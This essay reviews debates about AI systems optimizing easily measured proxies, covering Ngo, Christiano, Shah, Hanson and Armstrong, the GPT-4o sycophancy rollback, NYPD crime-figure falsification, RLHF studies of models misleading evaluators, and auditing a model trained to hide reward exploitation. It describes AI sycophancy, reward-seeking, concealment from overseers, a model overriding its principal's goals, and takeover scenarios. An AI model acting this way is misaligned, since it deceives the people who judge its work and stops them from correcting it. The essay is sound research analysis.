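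Developers mostly train AI systems with feedback that arrives within seconds, days or weeks, but running a company or a police force takes years. Ngo expected developers to teach general reasoning on short tasks and then rely on the system to apply it to long ones. He saw little reason to think that a system that could do this would strongly prefer measurable results.

Christiano first described how a system that can plan over 100 days might come to plan over 10,000:

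- It could spend the first day acquiring money or other flexible influence, and then fall back on its usual shorter plans.
- It could chain many short-term predictions together.
- It could work out by deduction which actions are good over the longer period.
- Having learned to group seconds into minutes and days into weeks, it could go on to group weeks into months and years.
- Its developers could lengthen the tasks in stages, from three seconds to thirty seconds to five minutes and beyond, which would weed out ways of reasoning that don't carry over.

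In most of these cases, the system would end up with a goal closely related to the one it had on short tasks. If that goal was easy to measure, the system would now pursue a similar one over decades. Christiano mainly argued that a system may learn to plan further ahead without learning to pursue goals that nobody can measure. He thought it "completely unclear" that success at long-term planning implied success at pursuing such goals.

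Ngo replied that the long version of a task is often a different task. Reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has very little in common with reducing it over ten years. Adding to someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original research. Training on the short version therefore leaves the long version badly underspecified. But following instructions is common to a huge range of tasks, so training has a better chance of specifying it. A system that had learned to follow instructions would have no strong bias towards measurable goals. Ngo added that this was an argument against only one kind of bad generalization, since he thought training could also encourage influence-seeking.

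Christiano thinks a very natural version of following instructions is doing whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Suppose a developer trains a system on 1,000 tasks, and the human graders judge 980 of them correctly but can be fooled on the other 20. A system that does what the instructions mean and one that aims only for high ratings will score equally well on the 980. The second will score better on the other 20, so it will have the higher total even though the developer wants the first.

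Ngo's answer depends on the order in which a system learns things. He argued that a system constantly sees its instructions but may never see its ratings. For most of its training it may have no concept of reward, much as humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. It will also be bad at deceiving people at first, so by the time it could exploit those 20 tasks, it may already care about what its instructions mean. Christiano doubted that systems would stay this naive. It seemed to him that even in 2021 systems were starting to respond to quirks in how people rated them, and could more or less build simple models of their overseers.

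### Checks that come after training

Ngo also distinguished between the feedback used in training, which must be cheap because developers need so much of it, and the checks people can make after a system is in use. He imagined academic disciplines, with thousands of researchers, studying what the most powerful systems do. A system that had never been trained against such checks would have had no practice at gaming them. Another participant guessed that a check could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one piece of training feedback, because people need to make the check only once.

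Christiano expected the difference to be much smaller. If the checks revealed a problem, developers would look for training methods that did well on them, and collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed quite realistic to him. Training that works on timescales from one second to one month already covers about six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds only a little more than one. He also argued that even the most expensive check, like the cheap feedback, is a judgment of how things look to people, which is a different kind of thing from what people really want and can hardly define.

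Ngo thought selecting systems by their long-term results would have very little influence on them, because it is so slow. A developer who waits a year for each result gets only ten rounds of trial and error in a decade. Humans achieve most of what they do through deliberate design and quick experiments. So if a system trained on one-week tasks does well over a year, either its designers have found a training method that keeps it from going badly wrong, or it is deceiving them on purpose, as in Part II.

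Ngo ended with no strong opinion on how likely systems were to learn to chase ratings. Christiano was also unsure. He put the chance of getting a good generalization, if people really try, at at least 25% or 50% and at most 50% or 75%. He thought a deeper problem was that nobody can test which training methods produce good generalization, because a system that pursues ratings and one that pursues influence would both look well behaved for a long time.

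If good generalization has a 50% chance, the gap step has at most a 50% chance, because it requires that generalization to fail. With the other five steps of the argument at 80% each, lowering the gap step from 80% to 50% reduces the product from about 26% to about 16%. Even 16% is too high for Part I, because some of the failures would produce systems with arbitrary goals, which belong in Part II.

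### Why measurability matters more than other weaknesses

In December 2019, a critic on LessWrong asked why measurability should get so much attention when machine learning is uneven in many other ways. At the time, it needed very large datasets, often labelled by hand, and it was poor at working out causes. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but economists have at most a few hundred data points on it, so machine learning might advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. The critic suspected that one could invent a failure story for each such weakness. "Easy to measure" also seemed a poor category, because even a broad reading leaves out important weaknesses, while a narrow one doesn't pick out any one interesting failure.

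Shah replied that he expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses eventually. He found the point about datasets somewhat convincing, but thought it would matter less as models got better at learning from unlabelled data (self-supervised learning). He also expected AI systems to learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure, though this seemed to him the advance most likely to fail.

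That is a fair reason to watch measurability more closely than the rest, but it gives little support to the gap step, since Shah expected this weakness to be overcome too. The exchange between Ngo and Christiano provides a better reason. A system that is bad at working out causes will usually produce visibly bad results, and its developers will want to fix it. If people can't measure what they want, they may not find out that anything needs fixing. The GDP example also shows that "measurable" has to mean measurable cheaply and often enough to train on, a narrower idea than the essay's.

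Two other commenters on *What failure looks like* thought that better measurement might close the gap. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values may be a complex combination of easily measured goals and a sophisticated picture of the world, in which case proxies could represent them. John Maxwell asked why developers couldn't try many measurements and keep the one that generalizes best. But to do that, they would need a way to recognize good results outside training, and Christiano doubts they will have one.

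Ngo raised a broader version of the same challenge, pointing out that Google's search engine optimizes mainly for easily measured quantities yet has greatly improved people's access to information. Christiano agreed that AI could benefit people enormously, but said he was concerned with their share of influence over the distant future. Ngo answered that someone could have written the same essay centuries ago about machines outcompeting human muscles. Christiano thought the cases were different because physical power serves one long-term goal about as well as another. Automated reasoning may be easier to apply to some goals than to others, namely those that extend what a system was trained on and those that happen to emerge most easily from training. This is his clearest argument for treating AI differently from earlier technologies, though it still depends on how AI systems generalize.

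### Goals that last only as long as the task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* (2024) questions an assumption that Ngo and Christiano both left largely unexamined, that a system able to plan far ahead will have long-term goals of its own. The essay mainly targets two other stories, in which an AI system either fakes good behaviour to pursue a hidden goal or comes to value reward above everything. Both stories require a system whose goals are the same in every situation and persist after the current task ends.

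A system could be very capable without being like that. If you asked it to make sure you got to a meeting next Thursday, it might set reminders and arrange your calendar for days ahead. If you then gave it a scientific question, it would pursue that instead. Its goals would come from each request, but it would always choose plans by the same standard, such as being helpful, harmless and honest. That standard could limit how it pursues a goal, just as a sprinter who badly wants a gold medal may still refuse to poison the other runners, even if nobody would find out.

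According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, Christiano leaves it ambiguous why his systems would develop longer-term goals. They may well have such goals if training tends to produce determined influence-seekers, but they may be much more modest if alignment is fairly easy. His essay therefore gives no independent argument to readers who doubt that AI will have longer-term goals.

This weakens Part II more than it weakens the gap step. Part I could begin with systems that get a new goal with each task, as long as each system pursues high ratings instead of doing what was asked. Many such systems could each mislead people about something different. It is harder to see why they would work together to prevent a repair, as they do at the end of Part I, if none of them has a goal beyond its current task. One commenter objected that a task may have no natural end, since a system that can hack could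 prolong it indefinitely.

Ngo later co-wrote a longer case for AI risk, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and readers found the same weak point in it. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of the paper, accepts that AI systems will have goals of some kind but asks why these would become broad enough to threaten civilization. An AI system that runs Walmart might try to make it profitable, as a human manager would, without wanting to control everything else. A reader of an earlier draft, *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, tried to predict how sceptical machine learning researchers would react, and thought the claims about large-scale goals were the least well argued.

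### What obedient models settle

AI models in 2025 and 2026 are good at following loosely worded instructions. If asked to tidy up a messy report or plan a holiday that small children will enjoy, they usually produce roughly what the user had in mind, although nobody has defined a metric for either task. Ngo was therefore right that general systems can learn to act on vague requests. Their success also rules out the crudest version of the gap step, which holds that machine learning is useful only where somebody can define a metric.

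Good behaviour on tasks that people can judge is weak evidence of what a model is trying to do. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* mentions InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was trained to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French, as if it had learned a general goal of obedience. But a model that had learned to please its raters would presumably try to please them in French as well. As long as people can judge the result, a model trying to help and a model trying to get a good rating will do much the same thing.

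Future training may also differ from today's. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* describes current models as nicer, more patient and more honest than humans. It also warns that human-level AI will be trained much more to act independently to produce economic value, and that a smaller share of its training will aim to make it helpful, harmless and honest. If so, the good behavior of today's models is a poor guide to how the systems in Part I, which run factories and police forces, would behave.

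Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is about systems that seek reward or deployment for its own sake, much like the ones Christiano described to Ngo. Many of them would be satisfied with little, so a person or another AI system trying to take power could easily bribe them to help. Once such a system is in use, seeking reward may no longer make sense, and the system might then reflect on its goals and end up with ones that are hard to predict. Christiano described a similar possibility in 2021, writing that a system might confirm that no training process was holding it to account any more and go through "a kind of existential crisis".

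A more informative test would use long tasks on which graders are easy to fool at first but can check the work properly later. The gap step would look much weaker if models did what people meant on these tasks as reliably as on tasks that anyone can check. But if their work got worse where graders couldn't initially spot the problems, the gap would be real, even if the models coped well with vague instructions.

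## Whether people would notice and correct a failing measure

A measure that has drifted from its goal does lasting harm only if people don't notice the drift or don't correct it. These are separate problems, since officers may know that their precinct's crime figures are false but have no power to change them. The six-step argument covers the first problem under concealment and the second under failed correction.

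The critic who in December 2019 questioned the focus on measurability also expected people to notice when a measure was failing. The critic's example was George Dantzig, the mathematician who developed the simplex algorithm in 1947. The algorithm finds the highest or lowest value a quantity, such as cost, can take within given limits. When Dantzig used it to plan his diet, the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to using common sense.

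The critic argued that people normally try a new method on everything they can think of, quickly find the problems it handles badly, and stop using it there, rarely with any large-scale harm. Somebody in 1950 might have worried that people in a society run on algorithms would forget about love and justice, which nobody can compute, but that didn't happen. In the critic's view, Christiano would need to explain why machine learning is different.

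### What happened to Dantzig's diet

Dantzig told the story in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes at length. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight. He wanted to eat fewer than 1,500 calories a day without feeling hungry, so he needed a measure of fullness. He chose the weight of a food minus the weight of its water, and fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer at the RAND Corporation.

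The vinegar was a data error. Dantzig's source listed it as a weak acid containing no water, so his formula counted every gallon as filling. The bouillon cubes revealed that the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt. Dantzig dissolved four cubes in a cup of hot water, had to spit it out, and called his doctor to ask why there was no limit. The doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and the next menu called for two pounds of bran. His wife, Anne, doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much. He capped the bran too, and the computer replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients. Anne then put him on a diet of her own, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

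The program did contribute something, so the critic was a little hard on it. But the story is less reassuring than it first looks. Capping the bran left the formula unchanged, and the computer's next diet relied on another food that scored well. The trouble ended because Anne could judge a dinner without the formula and refuse to cook it. In Christiano's 2021 story, nobody can judge a factory design that way.

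One reply to the critic on LessWrong was that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore, so finding out what it was good for carried almost no risk. The systems in Part I act on their own, and their mistakes can have effects before anybody reviews them. Their mistakes would also be subtler than prescribing 500 gallons of vinegar. Shah answered that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that there are few comparable cases in history. This answer weakens the precedent but doesn't provide other evidence to replace it. AI's share of the economy would have to pass through 10% and 50% before reaching 90%, and people could find and fix many bad measures along the way.

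### Unprecedented harm and better instruments

Ngo had a further reason to expect correction, though he admitted that many harmful uses of technology continue. Part I describes unprecedented harm, so other things being equal, he would expect unprecedented support for preventing it.

Ngo also thought an automated economy might be easier to observe than today's. Central planners now cannot see many of the most important variables. With automation, they could track far more of them and analyse the results with machine learning. Part I requires people to understand so little that they fail to notice a disaster, not just to be confused about some parts of the economy. Ngo also did not see why millions of systems with simple goals would all push in one direction. He expected their efforts mostly to cancel out, which would leave little organized resistance to fixing the problem.

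The argument from unprecedented harm depends on people feeling the harm, and the rising incomes of Part I could keep them from feeling it. Shah imagined a version in which everyone alive leads a great life, and so has little to protest about, although humanity has lost more than 99% of the future's potential value. However, none of the roughly six people interested in AI safety to whom Shah described this picture shared it. They found Part I convincing as a description of a world where daily life is worse than it is today. If they are right, Ngo's argument is much stronger.

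Adding more measures helps only if they are independent of what the AI systems are optimizing. Suppose a health ministry tracks 1,000 indicators from AI-run hospitals and replaces any system whose indicators look bad. The remaining systems will be those that keep all 1,000 looking good, whether by treating patients well or by other means. The ministry would learn more from ten indicators if it never rewarded or punished anyone based on them. The hundred extra cameras in Christiano's 2021 story have the same weakness.

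Ngo's point about cancelling out has some merit. A police system and a profit-seeking system have different goals, but both would gain from weaker auditors, because both do worse if auditors expose fraud. They would still need some way to act together on that shared interest.

### A toy model

A toy model illustrates how noticing and correcting depend on each other. Suppose the gap between a measure's reading and what people want grows by *g* points a month. People notice the gap when it reaches *d* points, then need *L* months to fix it. The gap keeps growing during the repair, so it peaks at *d* + *gL*. Suppose also that society can recover from any gap of up to 20 points, a number invented for this example.

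| Growth per month (*g*) | Size when noticed (*d*) | Months to fix (*L*) | Peak | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 23 | No |
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 22 | No |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 | Yes |

In the second row, people notice the gap as early as before and work just as fast, but the technology changes three times as quickly. In the third row, the system hides the gap until it reaches 16 points, and even slow growth becomes fatal. If people need six months to correct the gap, they can cope with growth of up to 2.5 points a month when they notice it at 5 points, but only about 0.7 when they notice it at 16.

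A patch that hides the gap without closing it is worse than it appears, because it delays the real repair. Suppose *g* is 1, people notice the gap at 5 points, and they spend six months on a patch that only removes the visible signs. By then the gap is 11. They notice it again at 16 and spend another six months on a real repair, by which time the gap has reached 22. If they had made the real repair the first time, the gap would have peaked at 11.

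The model assumes steady growth and no resistance to the repair, and it can't show which values are realistic. The time to correction varies widely in real cases. OpenAI withdrew a faulty chatbot update within days, but false crime reporting in New York continued for years after insiders complained publicly.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered with a line celebrating "the clean burn of hunger".

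OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI scores a model's replies in training with a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

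OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launching it. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the update.

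The A/B test could add little because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had started to reward. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on it. The testers' judgment was more independent, and it was the only check that detected a problem.

After the launch, OpenAI corrected the problem in roughly five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a launch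 even when the A/B results were good.

This is good evidence that people notice and correct bad measures, at least in favourable conditions. Any user could see the fault in a single conversation. One company controlled the model, still had the old version, and lost little by going back to it. A model that flattered people only slightly more might have pleased them without drawing complaints, so the case doesn't show how often milder flattery goes unreported.

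### New York's crime figures

In 1994, the New York Police Department began using CompStat, a management system in which precinct commanders had to answer for their areas' crime figures at regular and often combative meetings. Many people inside the department knew that officers were falsifying reports, and the unions said so publicly in 2004, but a full outside review did not appear until 2013.

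The best evidence of what insiders knew comes from Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*. They emailed 4,069 retired New York officers, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770 of them. Among officers who retired between 1981 and 1993, before CompStat, 30.3% said they personally knew of a crime report that someone had changed to make the figures look better. The share was 34.5% among those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and 55.5% among those who retired between 2002 and 2012. Officers described thefts reclassified as "lost property" and a robbery that a colleague split into two lesser offences.

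They also rated the pressure from their superiors on a scale from 1 to 10. The average pressure to downgrade serious crimes rose from 3.77 before CompStat to 4.16 in its early years and 5.63 later. Pressure to report crime accurately rose from 5.25 to 5.75 and then fell to 5.28.

These results show that manipulation was common, but they are weaker evidence that CompStat caused it. Nearly a third of the officers who retired before the system existed knew of falsified reports. Eterno and colleagues also told anyone who had retired since 1994 to count only what they had seen from that year on, so someone who left in 2010 had up to 16 years in which to come across a case, compared with at most three or four for someone who left in 1997. That difference alone would push up the figure for the last group. The rise in reported pressure is harder to explain this way.

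Senior officials resisted efforts to correct the problem. In 2005 Mark Pomerantz, who chaired the city's commission on police corruption, asked to see the department's crime reports. The department refused, Mayor Michael Bloomberg declined to intervene, and Pomerantz resigned. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come to the station. According to Morganteen (2013), Schoolcraft suffered retaliation for trying to expose the practice. It took the survey research and press coverage of the tapes before Police Commissioner Ray Kelly ordered an outside review in early 2011.

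The reviewers confirmed the problem but found it fairly small. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reported their estimate that police had left 619 felony assaults out of the 2009 figures, which listed more than 16,000, and 782 out of the 2010 figures. Restoring the missing crimes changed the increase between the two years from 4.8% to 5.4% for robberies and from 1.1% to 2% for felony assaults. Burglary and grand larceny still fell, though by slightly less. Eterno and colleagues point out that the review examined the department's auditing system and did not reopen the written complaints. An audit of paperwork would also tend to miss crimes that officers had refused to write down.

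Records kept outside the police department give a better idea of the total error. Zimring (2011), in *The City that Became Safe*, compared them with the police figures. Over 19 years in which reported homicides fell by 82%, the health authorities' own counts matched the police trend with a correlation of 0.999. The police reported a 94% fall in car theft, and insurance claims indicated a fall of just over 90%. New York did become much safer, and the officers quoted by Clarke, who thought the true fall was only half the reported one, were probably far too pessimistic, at least about the crimes that outsiders can count.

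The evidence on assault is less clear. Eterno and colleagues cite city health statistics in which emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits can rise for other reasons, such as a change in how hospitals record injuries, but a 90% increase needs an explanation. Defenders of the department, including City Journal, reply that a national survey of crime victims also matched the police figures. Eterno and colleagues answer that victims who report a crime rarely learn how the police classified it. City Journal also calls an earlier survey of police captains by Eterno and Silverman methodologically flawed.

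Other cities adopted similar systems. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, studied 47 large police departments from 1990 to 2013. Falsified records are hard to study because researchers see only the altered version. But police can also remove a rape from the statistics by declaring the report "unfounded", and the FBI publishes how often they do so. After a department adopted CompStat, the share of rapes it marked unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, an increase of 28% on the average of 6.8%. The shares of murders and car thefts marked unfounded showed no such change, so better record-keeping is an unlikely explanation. Eckhouse found no fall in serious crime. Pasha, who studied small and medium-sized cities over 14 years, found some reduction, but it varied by type of crime, and crime in the cities that adopted CompStat may already have been following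 a different trend.

Delay in discovering false crime records has harmed people. In 2002 a man carried out a series of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood, and the police, under pressure to show weekly reductions in crime, recorded them as trespassing and other minor offences. He grew bolder over two months, and nobody saw the pattern until he was caught and confessed, and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints. Eckhouse notes that any backlash over false figures tends to come long after the meetings at which commanders must answer for them. An officer with a meeting next week therefore risks little by falsifying a report.

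In the toy model, New York had a long repair time, and the gap grew slowly. The delay was serious for the people it harmed, but the figures never drifted so far that the city could no longer check them. Hospitals, insurers and health officials kept separate records, and officers could talk to researchers or carry a tape recorder.

Clarke warned that tampering with a measure may be harder to catch in machine learning systems than in human institutions, because outsiders can more or less understand how an institution works. Shah disagreed, arguing that researchers can inspect a neural network far more closely than a brain. A commenter called Ofer replied that it is still easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, since you can ask the editor. Shah expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language too. Today's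 language models do, though the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

### Can evaluators see through an answer built to please them?

Complaints and whistleblowers come late, and whether a fault lasts long enough to prompt them depends partly on the people who judge an AI system's work during training and testing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well such people cope with a model that has been learning to win approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

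The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They hired 35 people from a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models' output before and after RLHF, without telling the evaluators which version they were seeing.

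After the training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was barely more accurate. The evaluators' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In the worse of two versions of the reading task, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, when random guessing would have given 50%. Evaluators in that version accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards.

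The evaluators' comments suggested how this happened. On the reading task, the model picked out or invented evidence for its wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests people tended to try. This was partly by design. The researchers had noticed that their evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

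This apparently direct demonstration of concealment is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They say their evidence is incomplete because they did not redo everything, but they consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions. They also distinguish between feedback from paid annotators and feedback from ordinary users. GPT-4o went wrong after OpenAI had added feedback from ordinary users.

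The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. If the faults lie only in the training, the experiment is still evidence about the evaluators. With only three minutes and no outside help, they accepted most of the wrong answers from a model that had become good at persuading them. Careful readers can evidently do better, since the correct answers on the reading task came from groups of people who had worked without a time limit. An organization could have such readers check a random sample of its systems' work to estimate how often the quick checks fail.

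### Real repairs and band-aids

Shah expects the machine learning community to solve problems like these as they appear, rather than just apply "band-aid" fixes that stop working as systems become more capable. He thinks this is a likely crux of his disagreement with people who are more worried.

One commenter doubted that people would notice and correct a failing measure, citing the history of image generation. Until about 2014, researchers judged image models mainly by how much probability they assigned to real pictures. Then a new kind of model, the generative adversarial network, produced far more convincing images, and people largely dropped the old measure. It later became obvious that these models left out entire classes of images. Researchers tried many fixes, but the commenter thought most were hacks that still left the models well behind on the original measure. The commenter feared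 that developers would likewise do just enough about safety problems to justify carrying on.

Shah replied that people who want a few beautiful pictures may not care whether the model can produce every kind. He thought researchers accepted rough fixes when little depended on the result, and he asked for a case in which such a fix had caused real damage. In his view, whether people ignore a problem depends on how bad it would be and how compelling the evidence is. Companies keep using biased AI systems because they judge that the benefits outweigh the harm, and nobody believes the bias has been solved. He did not think the field would ignore compelling proof that any system above a certain size would kill everyone. If the long-term dangers are real, he expected the evidence for them to become stronger.

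The GPT-4o case fits Shah's view quite well, since OpenAI went beyond a quick change of instructions to restore the earlier model and promise new tests. New York fits it less well. The evidence there convinced many officers, but the people with the power to act were also taking credit for falling crime. In Christiano's 2021 story, the evidence never becomes compelling because the fixes end up hiding it. Another commenter raised a similar worry about laboratory testing, which fails if a system can tell that it is being tested and behaves well until its release. Shah's optimism therefore depends on the warning signs staying visible, and someone who already expects them to disappear has little reason to share it.

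One way to tell whether a fix has addressed the underlying problem is to check for faults it did not target. Suppose a company penalizes its purchasing system for inventing invoices. Auditors could then check for bribed suppliers and inflated prices, which the company has never penalized. If those become rarer too, the system has probably become more honest. If only the fake invoices disappear, the company has stopped one kind of cheating and should expect another to replace it.

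Researchers can test the auditors as well, by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In a 2025 exercise, four teams investigated a model whose makers had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward signal and to hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy for others to practise on. Because the fault was planted, an auditor who finds nothing wrong with this model has certainly missed something, while a clean audit of an ordinary system could also mean that the system is fine.

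Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on the team's own models, which nobody had told to mislead anyone. The bugs in those models' training may have affected this result too, so the test needs repeating on models trained in the usual way.

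## Whether markets and institutions already keep bad measures in check

The adoption step of the six-step argument holds that organizations will come to depend on AI systems that optimize for bad measures, because competition spreads such systems through business and government. But firms and governments have always relied on people who know more than they do and want different things. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and one of them, Robin Hanson, thinks their results count against Christiano's story.

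### Agents who know more than you do

A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows or does things the principal can't observe. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, can't easily tell whether the job needed a fourth week. An agency rent is the extra money this lack of oversight lets the agent earn, beyond the pay needed to hire them. If a builder would have taken the job for $10,000 and can safely bill $11,000, the rent is $1,000. The homeowner can lose more than the rent if the builder also does the wiring badly. Hanson calls it agency failure when a principal gets less of what they want because the agent is hard to manage.

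Hanson set out his objection in the blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* in April 2019. He thinks it plausible that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to the value agents create. Suppose your agents create $100 of value and you lose $10 of it. If better agents create $200 and you lose $20, you keep $180 instead of $90. You would be worse off than before only if you lost more than $110, or 55% of the value the new agents create. Hanson read Christiano as predicting a far greater loss, on the scale of an apocalypse.

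Hanson says economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a noisy guide to their effort, when they are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate with each other. He knows of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. Most models in the field already assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents agents earn in them are typically modest.

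Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better on average with more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who says that AI is radically different has the burden of arguing for it. He notes that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

That is a fair demand, but much of the argument depends on "all else being equal", and several conditions on Hanson's list could change along with intelligence. When nobody can judge a factory design on its merits, the designer can hide more. Copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily than human employees do, though they would also be easier to replace. Even if economists are right that intelligence alone does no harm, AI agents could still be harder to manage than human ones.

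### The child and the rival kingdom

Christiano answered in the comments that economists model both the principal and the agent as perfect reasoners, so their results don't cover a principal much less clever than the agent. He expected that models with a less clever principal would show costs similar to those of hidden information, since a fact you can deduce only in theory is still hidden from you.

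Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause agency problems, such as facts about an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more information of those kinds. He also said that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, that these models don't produce huge extra rents, and that Christiano should offer a concrete model if he thought otherwise.

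Shah pointed to a more basic limit of the standard models, which assume a rational principal who can always refuse to delegate. Such a principal hires an agent only if they expect to do at least as well as without one. Economists using these models therefore could not have found that delegation leaves people worse off, even if that outcome is realistic.

Christiano also changed the story of the child so that the danger comes when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, and the child must rely more on their own advisers to keep up. Eventually the rivalry and the organization needed to compete become too complicated for the child to understand. Hanson wanted a concrete model of this too, in which two competitors both lose when the pool of agents gets smarter.

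Suppose two equally strong kingdoms divide $100 of trade in proportion to their strength, so each gets $50. An adviser can raise a kingdom's strength by half for $5. If only one kingdom hires an adviser, it gets $60 and keeps $55 after the fee, while its rival gets $40. If both hire, each gets $50 and keeps $45. Each kingdom is better off hiring whatever its rival does, but when both hire, both end up $5 poorer than if neither had.

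This result depends on the trade staying at $100. If the advisers also increased the trade to more than $110, both kingdoms would gain. Hanson's view fits an economy in which capable agents mostly create new wealth, while Christiano's fits contests over things that don't grow, such as territory or military advantage. Real competition involves both, and the model doesn't show in what proportions.

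Christiano also replied that he cares about people's relative influence over the future as well as their absolute wealth. He did not think his scenario differed much from one in which AI systems save and eventually own most capital. Hanson had mentioned that possibility in his post, but as an old and separate worry. Christiano added that property rights in space are very weak, so humans could lose their influence over the stars even while their own output grew. Hanson answered that people will define and protect those rights once they become useful.

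In an earlier post, Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where you mostly want the locals to obey the law and respect your property. One commenter guessed that this view explained much of the disagreement between Hanson and Christiano, since Hanson seemed nearly satisfied with a comfortable retirement for humanity, while Christiano wanted human values to have a central influence.

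Phelps and Ranson later ran an experiment, which they described under Hanson's post in 2023. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the model's interests conflicted with its principal's. Both models overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while the newer GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its training. Two models are too few to show whether agency problems grow with capability.

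### Advisers who seize the throne

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took Hanson's example literally and looked at what happened to real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at age ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days.

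Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts, rivals and police can punish. Courts can imprison a fund manager who steals from a client, but they may be unable to punish a regent who controls the army. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions being able to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can count on this.

A list of child rulers deposed by their advisers leaves out those who kept their thrones. Advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, as Armstrong noted. One reader suggested comparing the rates. If advisers deposed child rulers no more often than adult ones, that would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't make betrayal more likely. Nobody in the discussion had the figures. Hanson similarly replied that a few examples hardly show that agency problems are larger on average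 when agents are smarter.

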